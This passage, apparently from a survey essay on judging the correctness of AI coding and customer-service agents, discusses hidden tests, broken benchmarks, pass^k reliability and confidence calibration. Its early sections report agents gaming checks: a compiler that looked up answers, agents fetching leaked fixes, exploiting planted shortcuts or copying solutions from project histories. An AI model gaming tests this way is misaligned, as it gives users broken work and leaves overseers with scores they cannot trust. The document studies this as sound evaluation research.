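Adding combined features to the visible tests helped on some tasks but not on others. The gap, Δ, fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points, so the improvement may amount to about three tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. The main agents ran GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the typical gap is probably smaller now.

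### Gaming or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues call any positive Δ reward hacking. The name suits the compiler that looked up its answers, but deliberate exploits like that were rare. More often, the agent had written a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces could not pass information to one another. One database built this way passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this was not deliberate. Few teachers would call it cheating if a student had similarly learned each chapter of a textbook but could not yet solve problems that draw on two of them.

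Under Krentsel and colleagues' definition, most of these failures are not reward hacking. The held-out tests add no new requirements, so a database that fails them breaks a requirement that was already in the specification but not covered by the visible tests. This is an evaluation gap, which the definition explicitly excludes. Read strictly, the definition would exclude even the compiler that looked up its answers, because that compiler also breaks the written specification. It counts as reward hacking only if one treats the visible test programs as a poor model of the programs that people will want to compile.

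*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, uses a narrower definition. It reserves the term for an agent that actively exploits a leak or a shortcut, for example by fetching the original fix from the internet. On this definition, the agent's actions matter as well as its score. In the team's training runs, agents that retrieved an existing solution passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. After the team began to filter out badly specified tasks and monitor the agents' actions, the share of benchmark tasks that agents solved by exploiting leaks or shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

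A planted shortcut gives clearer evidence because the experimenter knows what an agent could have achieved without it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tables of numbers and asked them to predict one column. In one task, the test rows came from the same sources as the training rows, so an agent could do well by looking up each source's earlier values, a trick that fails on new sources. On average, two AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Telling the agents not to rely on such shortcuts reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

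About 70% of the runs that the judges cleared scored worse on held-out data than on the public test, but usually by very little. Where the score was accuracy, the median gap was half a percentage point in these runs and 25 points in the runs classified as hacking. A small gap is therefore normal in honest work, and a very large one is a reason to look at how the agent got its result. However, the judges saw the held-out scores before they decided, so the difference between the two groups partly reflects how they classified the runs.

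Both kinds of program are wrong to the people who rely on the result, such as a customer whose query fails, but the two problems need different remedies. Unfinished work may need a better model or more time, while an agent that exploits the check will keep doing so until somebody changes the check or what the agent can access.

Sometimes the fault lies in what the tests cover rather than in the agent. Zhao and colleagues examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler had passed a demanding suite of over 900 test programs. In their own benchmark, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected but accepted, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The original suite contained only valid programs, so neither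 Claude nor its supervisors had any sign that something was missing.

### Checks that reject good work

Checks can also be incomplete and reject work that people would accept. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks.

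In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description never mentions that name, so a patch that fixes the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. The first kind of fault affected 35.5% of the audited tasks, and the second affected 18.8%.

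These percentages apply to tasks that were hard for a model, where faults are most likely. The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If the other tasks are sound, an agent that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

The study of maintainers counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. In a spot check of 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, the maintainers found a valid patch for only one task. That sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that it understated how often the tests reject valid patches. If the tests rejected some patches that the maintainers would have merged, the true difference between the two scores was smaller than 24.2 points.

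OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks and could reproduce parts of the original fixes from memory. A model that can reproduce the name get_annotation from its training data can pass a test that a better programmer who had never seen the name would fail. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

It later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI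 estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the blog post *swe bench pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

Some tests required details that the description left open, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with the best score, 80.3%, must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the whole set. Weak tests could explain part of this, and so could memorization or access to the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

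Benchmark designers have started to build people's standards of acceptance into their checks. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source maintainers defined what they would merge, with about 40 hours of work on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that graders mark each patch against a weighted list of criteria, and that a patch scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker. Cognition reports 81% fewer false acceptances than SWE-bench Pro, but it sells a coding agent, so an outside replication would be useful. The approach narrows the requirement gap, but few companies could spend that much time on each piece of everyday work.

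### Unreliable judges

Critics can object that human acceptance is a poor standard because people are inconsistent. The maintainers in the March study rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had once merged. Standards may have risen since then, or another maintainer may have had different taste. Either way, the same patch can count as correct or incorrect depending on who reviews it and when.

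This inconsistency also affects the arithmetic. Suppose that a fraction q of an agent's patches is truly acceptable, that maintainers accept 68% of acceptable patches, and that they accept a fraction b of unacceptable ones by mistake. The rate that a study observes is then

observed acceptance = 0.68q + b(1 − q).

Dividing by 0.68, as the researchers did, gives the right q only if b is zero. If the observed rate is 34% and b is 0, q is 50%. If b is 0.1, q is (0.34 − 0.1)/(0.68 − 0.1), or 41%. The study has no estimate of b because it included no patches known to be bad. The 68% is also uncertain. It is based on only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and the published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

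Everyday merge decisions are even noisier evidence of correctness. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests (proposals to merge a patch) that maintainers had labelled as worthless AI output. In most cases the maintainers gave no reason. The reasons they did give ranged from code that would not build to a feeling that it looked like AI, which is a judgment about who wrote the patch and not about whether it works.

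Maintainers also differ so much that overall merge rates can mislead. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares pull requests by people with pull requests by agents whose involvement nobody had disclosed, all for code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of the agents' requests and 78.9% of the people's. Within the same project, however, the agents' requests were 4.0 percentage points less likely to be merged, probably because agents do more of their work in projects that merge almost everything.

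People can also be wrong to accept work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agent-written patches meant to make software faster, found no association between including a test and getting merged. Most of the merged patches that had tests came with ones that also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was not evidence of an improvement. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written pull requests after projects had merged them. The odds that one later needed a fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. The ones that needed fixing had looked almost the same as the others when they were merged, so a more careful reviewer might not have caught them.

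Defenders of the view can answer part of this objection well. A hurried decision is evidence of what people want, but like any evidence it can be mistaken. The reviewer who found the random-number generator would have called the store unacceptable at any time if he or she had known how it worked. Defenders can therefore say that correctness depends on the judgement the responsible people would reach if they understood what the software does in the conditions where they use it. Krentsel and colleagues define intent in roughly this way, and they hold that successful use can expose errors but cannot prove their absence.

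The reply doesn't help when well-informed people want different things, as the customer and the airline may over the upgrade loophole. Somebody needs the authority to decide, and Krentsel and colleagues count only the judgments of people who have it. That makes the standard workable inside a company, but it also means that a booking agent could be "correct" while treating customers badly, if the airline accepts that.

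The Qwen Team notes that expert review reflects what people want and is hard to game, but there are not enough experts to review everything agents produce. Most workflows will therefore keep using automated checks in place of expert review, and their designers need to know how good a substitute those checks are.

### A study that would settle how well checks track acceptance

None of the existing studies fully answers this question. The study with maintainers was small and used older agents. SpecBench compares tests with other tests, and merge records reflect each project's habits as well as the quality of the work.

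A better study would take a random sample of real requests from several projects and let current agents revise their work after comments, as people do. It would send reviewers some outputs that failed the check as well as some that passed, because otherwise nobody can estimate how often the check rejects good work. At least two people who rely on the code would judge each output separately, without knowing its author, and give their reasons. The study would also include more human work than before, because measuring an acceptance rate near 68% to within 5 points takes about 330 patches, seven times as many as the March study had. Adding patches with known faults would supply the missing estimate of b.

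The researchers would then follow the outputs for several months, as *Who Finishes the Job?* did, to find the errors that reviewers missed. This is harder for rejected patches, since a project doesn't normally run them. The researchers could run a random selection of them on a copy of the system that receives real requests but whose answers nobody uses. Engineers already test risky changes this way.

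The most useful comparison would be between how often the check's result matches a reviewer's judgment and how often two reviewers agree. If the rates are about equal, the check predicts acceptance about as well as a second reviewer would. If the check's rate is much lower, the reviewers' written reasons will show what it misses. An airline could run the same study on its flight changes, with customers and fare specialists as the reviewers. It would probably learn first how often those two groups disagree.

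## The view that an agent is correct only if it succeeds on repeated runs

Some researchers judge the agent rather than a single result, and call it correct only if it would handle the same request properly every time. They do so because a check or a reviewer judges a result that already exists, whereas an airline that lets an agent change flights with no employee watching has to decide in advance whether to trust its results.

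### Why an unattended agent needs to work every time

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) base their case for this view on safety engineering. Engineers who certify aircraft or nuclear reactors want a system to respond the same way under the same conditions, not just to perform well on average, and they set explicit limits on how often it may fail dangerously. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

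How reliable an agent has to be depends on whether a person checks its output before it takes effect. A programmer reads a coding assistant's suggestion before using it, so a bad one wastes a minute of her time. An agent that handles customers alone acts without that check. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

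Supporters of this view give the example of an airline's AI agent that receives the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times and denies it twice. Two customers in identical circumstances then get different answers, which could damage the airline's reputation and make it legally liable. Someone who checked only one of the five runs would not see the inconsistency.

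Retrying helps only if someone notices the failure. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, examined 79,853 failed runs by agents on business tasks such as refunds and bookings. In 81% of them, the agent had used a tool that changes records and had ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no error message. Most of these failures would have looked like successes to the customer.

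"Every time" can't be meant literally, since even the aviation target allows some failures. To apply the view, testers have to choose how many successes in a row are enough.

### Pass^k and how to estimate it

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this along with τ-bench in 2024. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k independent runs on the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a single run on a task succeeds with probability p, then for that task

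pass^k = pᵏ.

"τ-bench: A Benchmark for Tool-Agent-User Interaction in Real-World Domains" treats pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, as suitable for programming, where tests can identify the attempt that worked. For customer service, it proposes pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which falls as k grows. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 90% chance of success on each one has a pass^8 of 43% and a pass^20 of 12%. To have a 90% chance of handling 100 identical requests without a failure, an agent needs about a 99.9% chance of success on each request.

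As with pass@k, testers estimate pass^k by counting groups of runs. If c of an agent's n runs at a task succeed, the share of groups of k that contain only successes is

C(c,k)/C(n,k),

which is unbiased for the same reason. The plug-in alternative is (c/n)ᵏ.

The unbiased and plug-in estimates of pass^8 can differ widely. If an agent succeeds in 8 runs out of 10, only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failures, so the unbiased estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in formula gives a higher figure, 0.8⁸ or 16.8%, because it can count the same successful run more than once.

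Both estimates are very uncertain. Suppose p really is 0.8, so the true pass^8 is 16.8%. A tester who runs the agent ten times could get any of these results:

| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20.0% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | 1.7% or less |

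Over many such experiments, the unbiased estimate averages 16.8% and the plug-in estimate 28.7%. The plug-in formula overestimates pass^k, though it underestimates pass@k, because the curve pᵏ gets steeper as p rises, as Milletarì and Kundu explain. The standard deviation is about 30 percentage points for either formula. A tester who sees 8 successes in 10 can say with 95% confidence only that p is between about 49% and 94%. Pass^8 could then be anywhere from 0.3% to 63%, so for a single task neither the unbiased estimate of 2.2% nor the plug-in estimate of 16.8% is precise enough to be very informative.

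Averaging over a large benchmark cancels most of the random error but not the bias. With 500 tasks like this one, the average of the unbiased estimates would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, while the average of the plug-in estimates would still be about 12 points too high.

### Two agents that each average 70%

Two agents can have the same average score on a leaderboard even though one is erratic and the other is steady. The erratic agent might succeed 70% of the time on every task, while the steady one always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the others.

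| Measure | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Pass@3 | 97.3% | 70% |
| Pass^3 | 34.3% | 70% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.16 | 1 |

A company that can reliably check results, and for which failures are harmless, should choose the erratic agent, because three attempts will nearly always include a success. For a company that acts on the first result, the choice is less obvious than the pass^3 scores suggest, because both agents get 30% of first attempts wrong if the tasks are equally common. The steady agent becomes the better choice once the company has learned which requests it fails and sends those to an employee. The company can't do this with the erratic agent, which may fail on any request.

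The last row of the table uses a measure that Rabanser and colleagues defined in order to separate consistency from the rate of success. If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ₜ of its runs on task t, and there are T tasks, then

outcome consistency = (1/T) × the sum over all tasks of (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

The formula divides the variance of the outcomes, p̂(1 − p̂), by its maximum of 0.25, which occurs when half the runs succeed, and subtracts the result from 1. This gives 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), which equals (2p̂ − 1)². A task contributes 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time.

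An agent that fails every task on every run therefore has perfect outcome consistency. The measure describes only how repeatable the outcomes are, so testers also need the success rate to judge correctness. It is also too high on average with few runs, because chance pushes p̂ away from the true p. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score 0.33 on average instead of 0.16, and an agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 instead of 0.

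### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues applied this and 11 other measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They also attempted 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

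The measures fall under consistency, robustness, predictability (which concerns an agent's stated confidence) and safety. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Safety is reported separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time could have a high average even if it does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

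Most of the agents handled failing tools and rearranged data well, but many did worse when the researchers only rephrased the request. This matters at an airline desk, where customers phrase the same request in different ways. An agent that passes ten runs with one wording may fail some of them if the wording varies.

The evidence for a general plateau has some weaknesses. It includes only 26 airline tasks, and each benchmark used only one software framework around the models. Robustness also makes up a third of the overall score, and two of robustness's three components were already near their maximum for most models, leaving little room for improvement. This weighting partly explains the slow growth of the overall score, but not the low outcome consistency, which also appears in the separate figures.

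### Twenty runs at each of 507 business tasks

Li and colleagues collected far more runs per task, with 20 for each of 18 models. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks, which makes 10,140 runs per model. The tasks come from online retail, travel, car insurance, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. As in τ-bench, a language model plays the customer or employee, and a program compares the final database with the expected one. For 30 of the tasks, the agent's last message must also meet certain conditions.

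The table shows seven of the strongest models, ordered by average success rate. The last two columns give the share of tasks that each model passed at least once and the share it passed every time.

| Model | Average success rate (pass@1) | Passed at least once in 20 runs | Passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
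| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth by average success rate but second by the share of tasks it passed every time. It passed 231 tasks in all 20 runs, 147 in none, and 129 in only some, so it is close to the steady agent. Kimi-K3 has nearly the same average but had mixed results on 408 tasks, so it resembles the erratic agent. An airline that could check results and safely repeat failed attempts would do better with Kimi-K3. An airline that wanted to know in advance which requests it could leave to an agent would find more than three times as many with GPT-6 Astra.

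For most of these models, the last column differs from the pass^20 that Li and colleagues report. They chose the plug-in formula because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so it hardly distinguishes between models on hard tasks. But the plug-in formula tends to overestimate pass^20. For a task that an agent passes 95% of the time, the true pass^20 is 35.8%, but the plug-in estimate from 20 runs averages 51.9%. GPT-5.4's published pass^20 is 30.6%, but it passed only 25.2% of the tasks in all 20 runs. Claude Opus 5's published figure equals the share of tasks it passed in all 20 runs, which the plug-in formula could not have produced for a model with mixed results on 160 tasks. That share is the unbiased estimate of pass^20, and using it for every model makes the figures comparable. GPT-6 Astra ranks second on either figure.

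Part of the inconsistency may come from the test itself. The simulated customers word their replies differently from run to run, and they sometimes make things up. Two AI judges flagged 6.3% of the customers' follow-up messages for unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they examined. The rate was 10.4% in conversations with GPT-5.4 and 1.7% in those with Claude Opus 5, so the simulated customers may account for a little of the difference between these two models. Technical errors, such as a failed request to the model's provider, also count as failures, so a single one is enough to keep a model from succeeding on all 20 runs. A technical error is as bad for the customer as any other failure, but it isn't evidence about the model.

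The benchmark *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also ranks models differently by average score and by repeated success. It gave 14 models three runs at each task, with tasks ranging from office work to video analysis. On the tasks that all 14 attempted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed the most tasks in all three runs (70.4%). The researchers then made tools fail at random, as real services do. Pass@3, which requires only one success in three runs, hardly changed, while pass^3, which requires three, fell by up to 24 percentage points.

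### Randomness and unclear instructions

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing the randomness in how language models choose words makes agents reliable. It used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate an ordinary desktop computer. A strong agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

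The researchers ran three smaller models at temperature zero, using software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on batch size. Two of the models became more reliable, but the number of tasks the third solved reliably fell by 20. All three still had a lower pass^3 than average success rate, so they still solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another. Removing the randomness can also make a model repeat a poor choice every time.

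Clearer instructions helped more consistently. The researchers rewrote the tasks to state what the check would look for. This raised the share of tasks that each of three stronger models solved in all three runs, from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5.

So pass^k partly measures how vague the request is. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and the check accepts only one, an agent that chooses differently from run to run looks unreliable even if it carries out both correctly. An airline could remove some of this ambiguity by having the agent ask the customer which flight she means. A more capable model would not necessarily help, since the request doesn't specify which reading is right.

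### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on how small a difference the testers want to detect. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, an agent's score typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points from one run of the whole benchmark to the next. Let σ be this standard deviation and δ the true difference between two agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

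n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

runs of the benchmark. That comes to 2 runs for a difference of 5 points, 9 for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. Thirty-six runs are 18,000 attempts per agent. A company that announces a 1-point improvement after running each model once has shown very little.

Those figures are for deciding which agent does better on the same 500 tasks. An airline wants to know how an agent will do on requests that aren't in any benchmark, and for that purpose the choice of tasks is a second source of error. If the tasks are a random sample of M from all the possible ones, and the agent has N runs at each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of its average score as

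(τ² + the average of p(1 − p)/N) / M.

Here τ² is the variance of p from task to task. More runs shrink only the second term, whereas more tasks shrink both. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total attempts | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 6.8 points |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 6.5 points |
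| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |

A common mistake is to treat 20 runs of each of 20 tasks as 400 independent pieces of evidence. When Milletarì and Kundu simulated this case, the mistaken calculation gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3.

Testers with a fixed number of runs can best measure an average score by spreading them over as many different tasks as possible. An unbiased estimate of pass^k requires at least k runs of every task, so the same number of runs covers fewer tasks. With 400 runs, testers can measure average success well or estimate pass^20 on 20 tasks, but they can't do both.

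Even 20 successes in 20 runs are weak evidence that an agent will always succeed. At 95% confidence, they show only that it fails less than about 14% of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand runs would take about 3,000 runs at the same task without a failure. Aviation standards are far too strict for anyone to show that an agent meets them through repeated runs alone.

Comparing two agents is easier if both attempt the same tasks, because a hard task lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on 104 help-desk tasks from Thinkingbox's bank. The average scores were 47.9% and 62.4%, each with a standard error of at least 3 points, but the 14.5-point difference had a standard error of only 1.2 points.

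Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare reliability in a similar way, with McNemar's test. They count the tasks that an agent solves on every run under the new conditions but not the old (b), and the tasks for which the reverse is true (c). The statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 30 tasks become reliable and 10 stop being so, the statistic is 10, which is strong evidence of improvement. If 130 become reliable and 110 stop, the net gain is again 20 tasks, but the statistic is 1.7 and chance could easily explain it.

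### Whether capable agents will be reliable anyway

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether their failures fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks. Measuring reliability separately from accuracy may become unnecessary if agents keep improving, because an agent that succeeds at everything succeeds every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true of a perfect agent but consider it nearly irrelevant in practice, because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as the old ones become easy.

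How far each side is right depends on k and on the agent's average success rate, a. Pass^k is at least aᵏ, the value for an erratic agent, and at most a, the value for a steady one. With a = 70%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 5.8% to 70%, so the average is a poor guide to consistency. With a = 99%, it must be between 92.3% and 99%, so measuring it separately adds little. The best average on Thinkingbox was 66.5%, where the range is still wide. The range also widens as k grows. If an airline gets the same simple request a thousand times a day, pass^1000 for an agent that averages 99% could be anywhere from almost 0% to 99%.

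Training can also make an agent more consistent without much changing what it can do. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on similar tasks, rewarding it for passing the check, and its average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu found that the share of tasks it could solve at least once in 20 runs (pass@20) was almost unchanged, while its estimated pass^k went up. The model had mainly learned to be more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

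### When variety is useful

People don't always want an agent to do the same thing twice. An agent that helps with brainstorming is no use if it keeps offering the same ideas, and one that always follows the same steps may get stuck where a more flexible agent would find another way. Rabanser and colleagues agree that consistency is not always desirable, but reply that users can weight each of their measures differently or leave it out. They give creative work as an example of when to leave out the measures that compare an agent's steps.

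The objection applies mainly to those measures. Pass^k measures only whether runs succeed, so a brainstorming agent can produce different ideas every day and still have a pass^k of 100% if people find each list useful. Pass^k falls only when some runs produce a result that nobody should accept.

Success on repeated runs is the wrong measure of correctness when one success is enough and failures do no harm. For example, a mathematician with a proof checker may even prefer an agent whose attempts differ as much as possible.

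## The view that correctness includes knowing how likely the result is to be right

An airline whose agent sometimes gets things wrong needs to know which results to doubt. Some researchers therefore treat this knowledge as part of correctness and think a workflow should deliver each result with a trustworthy estimate of how likely the result is to be right.

### Results that nobody can check in time

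The case for this view is strongest when no check is available. Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent whether her travel insurance would cover a cancellation because her father is ill. No database contains the answer, and the insurer may take weeks to decide. If the agent answers "yes" and is wrong, she cancels and loses the fare. If it answers that cover is likely but far from certain, she can phone the insurer before cancelling. The agent has misjudged the policy in both cases, but the mistake does less harm when she knows the answer is uncertain.

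The airline benefits too. Suppose the agent gives 100 such answers and 90 are right. If it doesn't indicate which answers are doubtful, an employee has to review all 100 to catch the ten errors. If it marks 15 as doubtful and those include nine of the errors, the employee can review just those 15 and miss only one error.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that good confidence estimates let users decide whether to act on a result, verify it or pass the task to someone else. They even prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent needs the estimate while it works. For example, a flight-booking agent has to choose between finalising a reservation and asking about dates, budget or layovers, and the customer's reply can remove the doubt before the customer pays.

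### Four measures on ten bookings

An agent's confidence is calibrated if the results to which it attaches confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. Let Y be 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence. Then calibration means that

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every value p that the agent states. The invented bookings below come from an agent that falls short of this.

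| Booking | Stated confidence | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 each |
| 5 | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| 6 and 7 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 each |
| 8 and 9 | 70% | No | 0.49 each |
| 10 | 20% | No | 0.04 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. Testers group the results by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Here the agent was right on 80% of the bookings at 90% confidence, 50% of those at 70%, and none at 20%. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so

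ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.15.

The result can depend on how testers choose the groups, because gaps in opposite directions cancel within a group. Small samples also inflate the result. Five bookings cannot have a success rate of 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated agent would show a gap of at least 10 points in the first group.

The Brier score avoids grouping. It is the average of (c − Y)², the last column of the table, which comes to 2.05/10 = 0.205. Lower is better. If the true chance of success is p and the agent states c, the expected squared error is

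p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when c equals p. A score with this property is a "proper scoring rule", because an agent can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. Plain distance, |c − Y|, is not proper. With a true chance of 70%, an agent that states 70% has an expected distance of 0.42, and one that states 100% has only 0.30.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right results from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is easier to understand as a count of pairs. Six right and four wrong bookings make 24 pairs. The right booking has the higher confidence in 14 of them, the two are tied in 8, and the wrong one is higher in 2. Counting a tie as half gives

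AUROC = (14 + 4)/24 = 0.75.

A value of 1 means that every right result has higher confidence than every wrong one, and random confidence values would average 0.5. Ties are common because agents' confidence figures tend to be round. The formula printed in Rabanser and colleagues' paper gives no credit for ties and, if applied literally, would lower this agent's figure to 0.58.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973. For the ten bookings it is

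0.205 = 0.025 − 0.060 + 0.240.

The 0.025 is the average squared gap between confidence and success rate, which calibration would reduce to zero. The 0.060 measures how much the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate of 60%, and a larger value improves the score. The 0.240 is 0.6 × 0.4, which depends only on how often the agent succeeds.

### An agent that always states 60%

An agent can easily be calibrated without any information about individual bookings. If it is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 60% to every result, it is perfectly calibrated, but an employee with time to review three bookings might as well pick them at random. The table compares this agent with the one above and with a third that has the opposite fault.

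| Agent, right on 6 bookings out of 10 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 90%, 70% or 20%, as above | 0.15 | 0.205 | 0.75 |
| Always states 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| States 99% when right and 98% when wrong | 0.40 | 0.384 | 1 |

The agent that always states 60% is the best of the three if judged by ECE alone. For this reason, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE. Calibration can also improve in practice when discrimination does not. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved in recent models, while discrimination had improved on only one of their two benchmarks.

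Poor calibration is usually the easier fault to fix. An airline that had kept records of the third agent's bookings would notice that the ones it rated 98% were wrong, and could relabel the figures. Relabelling can't help with the agent that always states 60%, because it gives its failures and successes the same number. But poor calibration can do a lot of damage before anyone notices it. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a software team blocks a code change whenever an agent is more than 85% confident that the change contains a bug. The agent's 90% warnings are right only 55% of the time, so the policy has held up dozens of good changes.

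### From single steps to a whole run

A flight change might take ten steps, from looking up the reservation to charging the card. If each step is 95% likely to be right and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An agent that reports 95% confidence at each step may be perfectly calibrated for individual steps, but a customer who takes 95% as her chance of getting the right ticket has an estimate that is far too high.

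Lin and colleagues separate two properties:

- Step calibration: among the steps to which the agent attaches confidence p, a fraction p succeed.
- Trajectory calibration: at each point t in a run, among the runs that reach t and have an estimated chance r of final success, a fraction r do succeed.

The second definition has to hold separately at each point in a run. Otherwise, an agent that is too cautious early and too confident late could look calibrated on average, even though an airline acts on the late estimates just before a payment. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, pooling all the points hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

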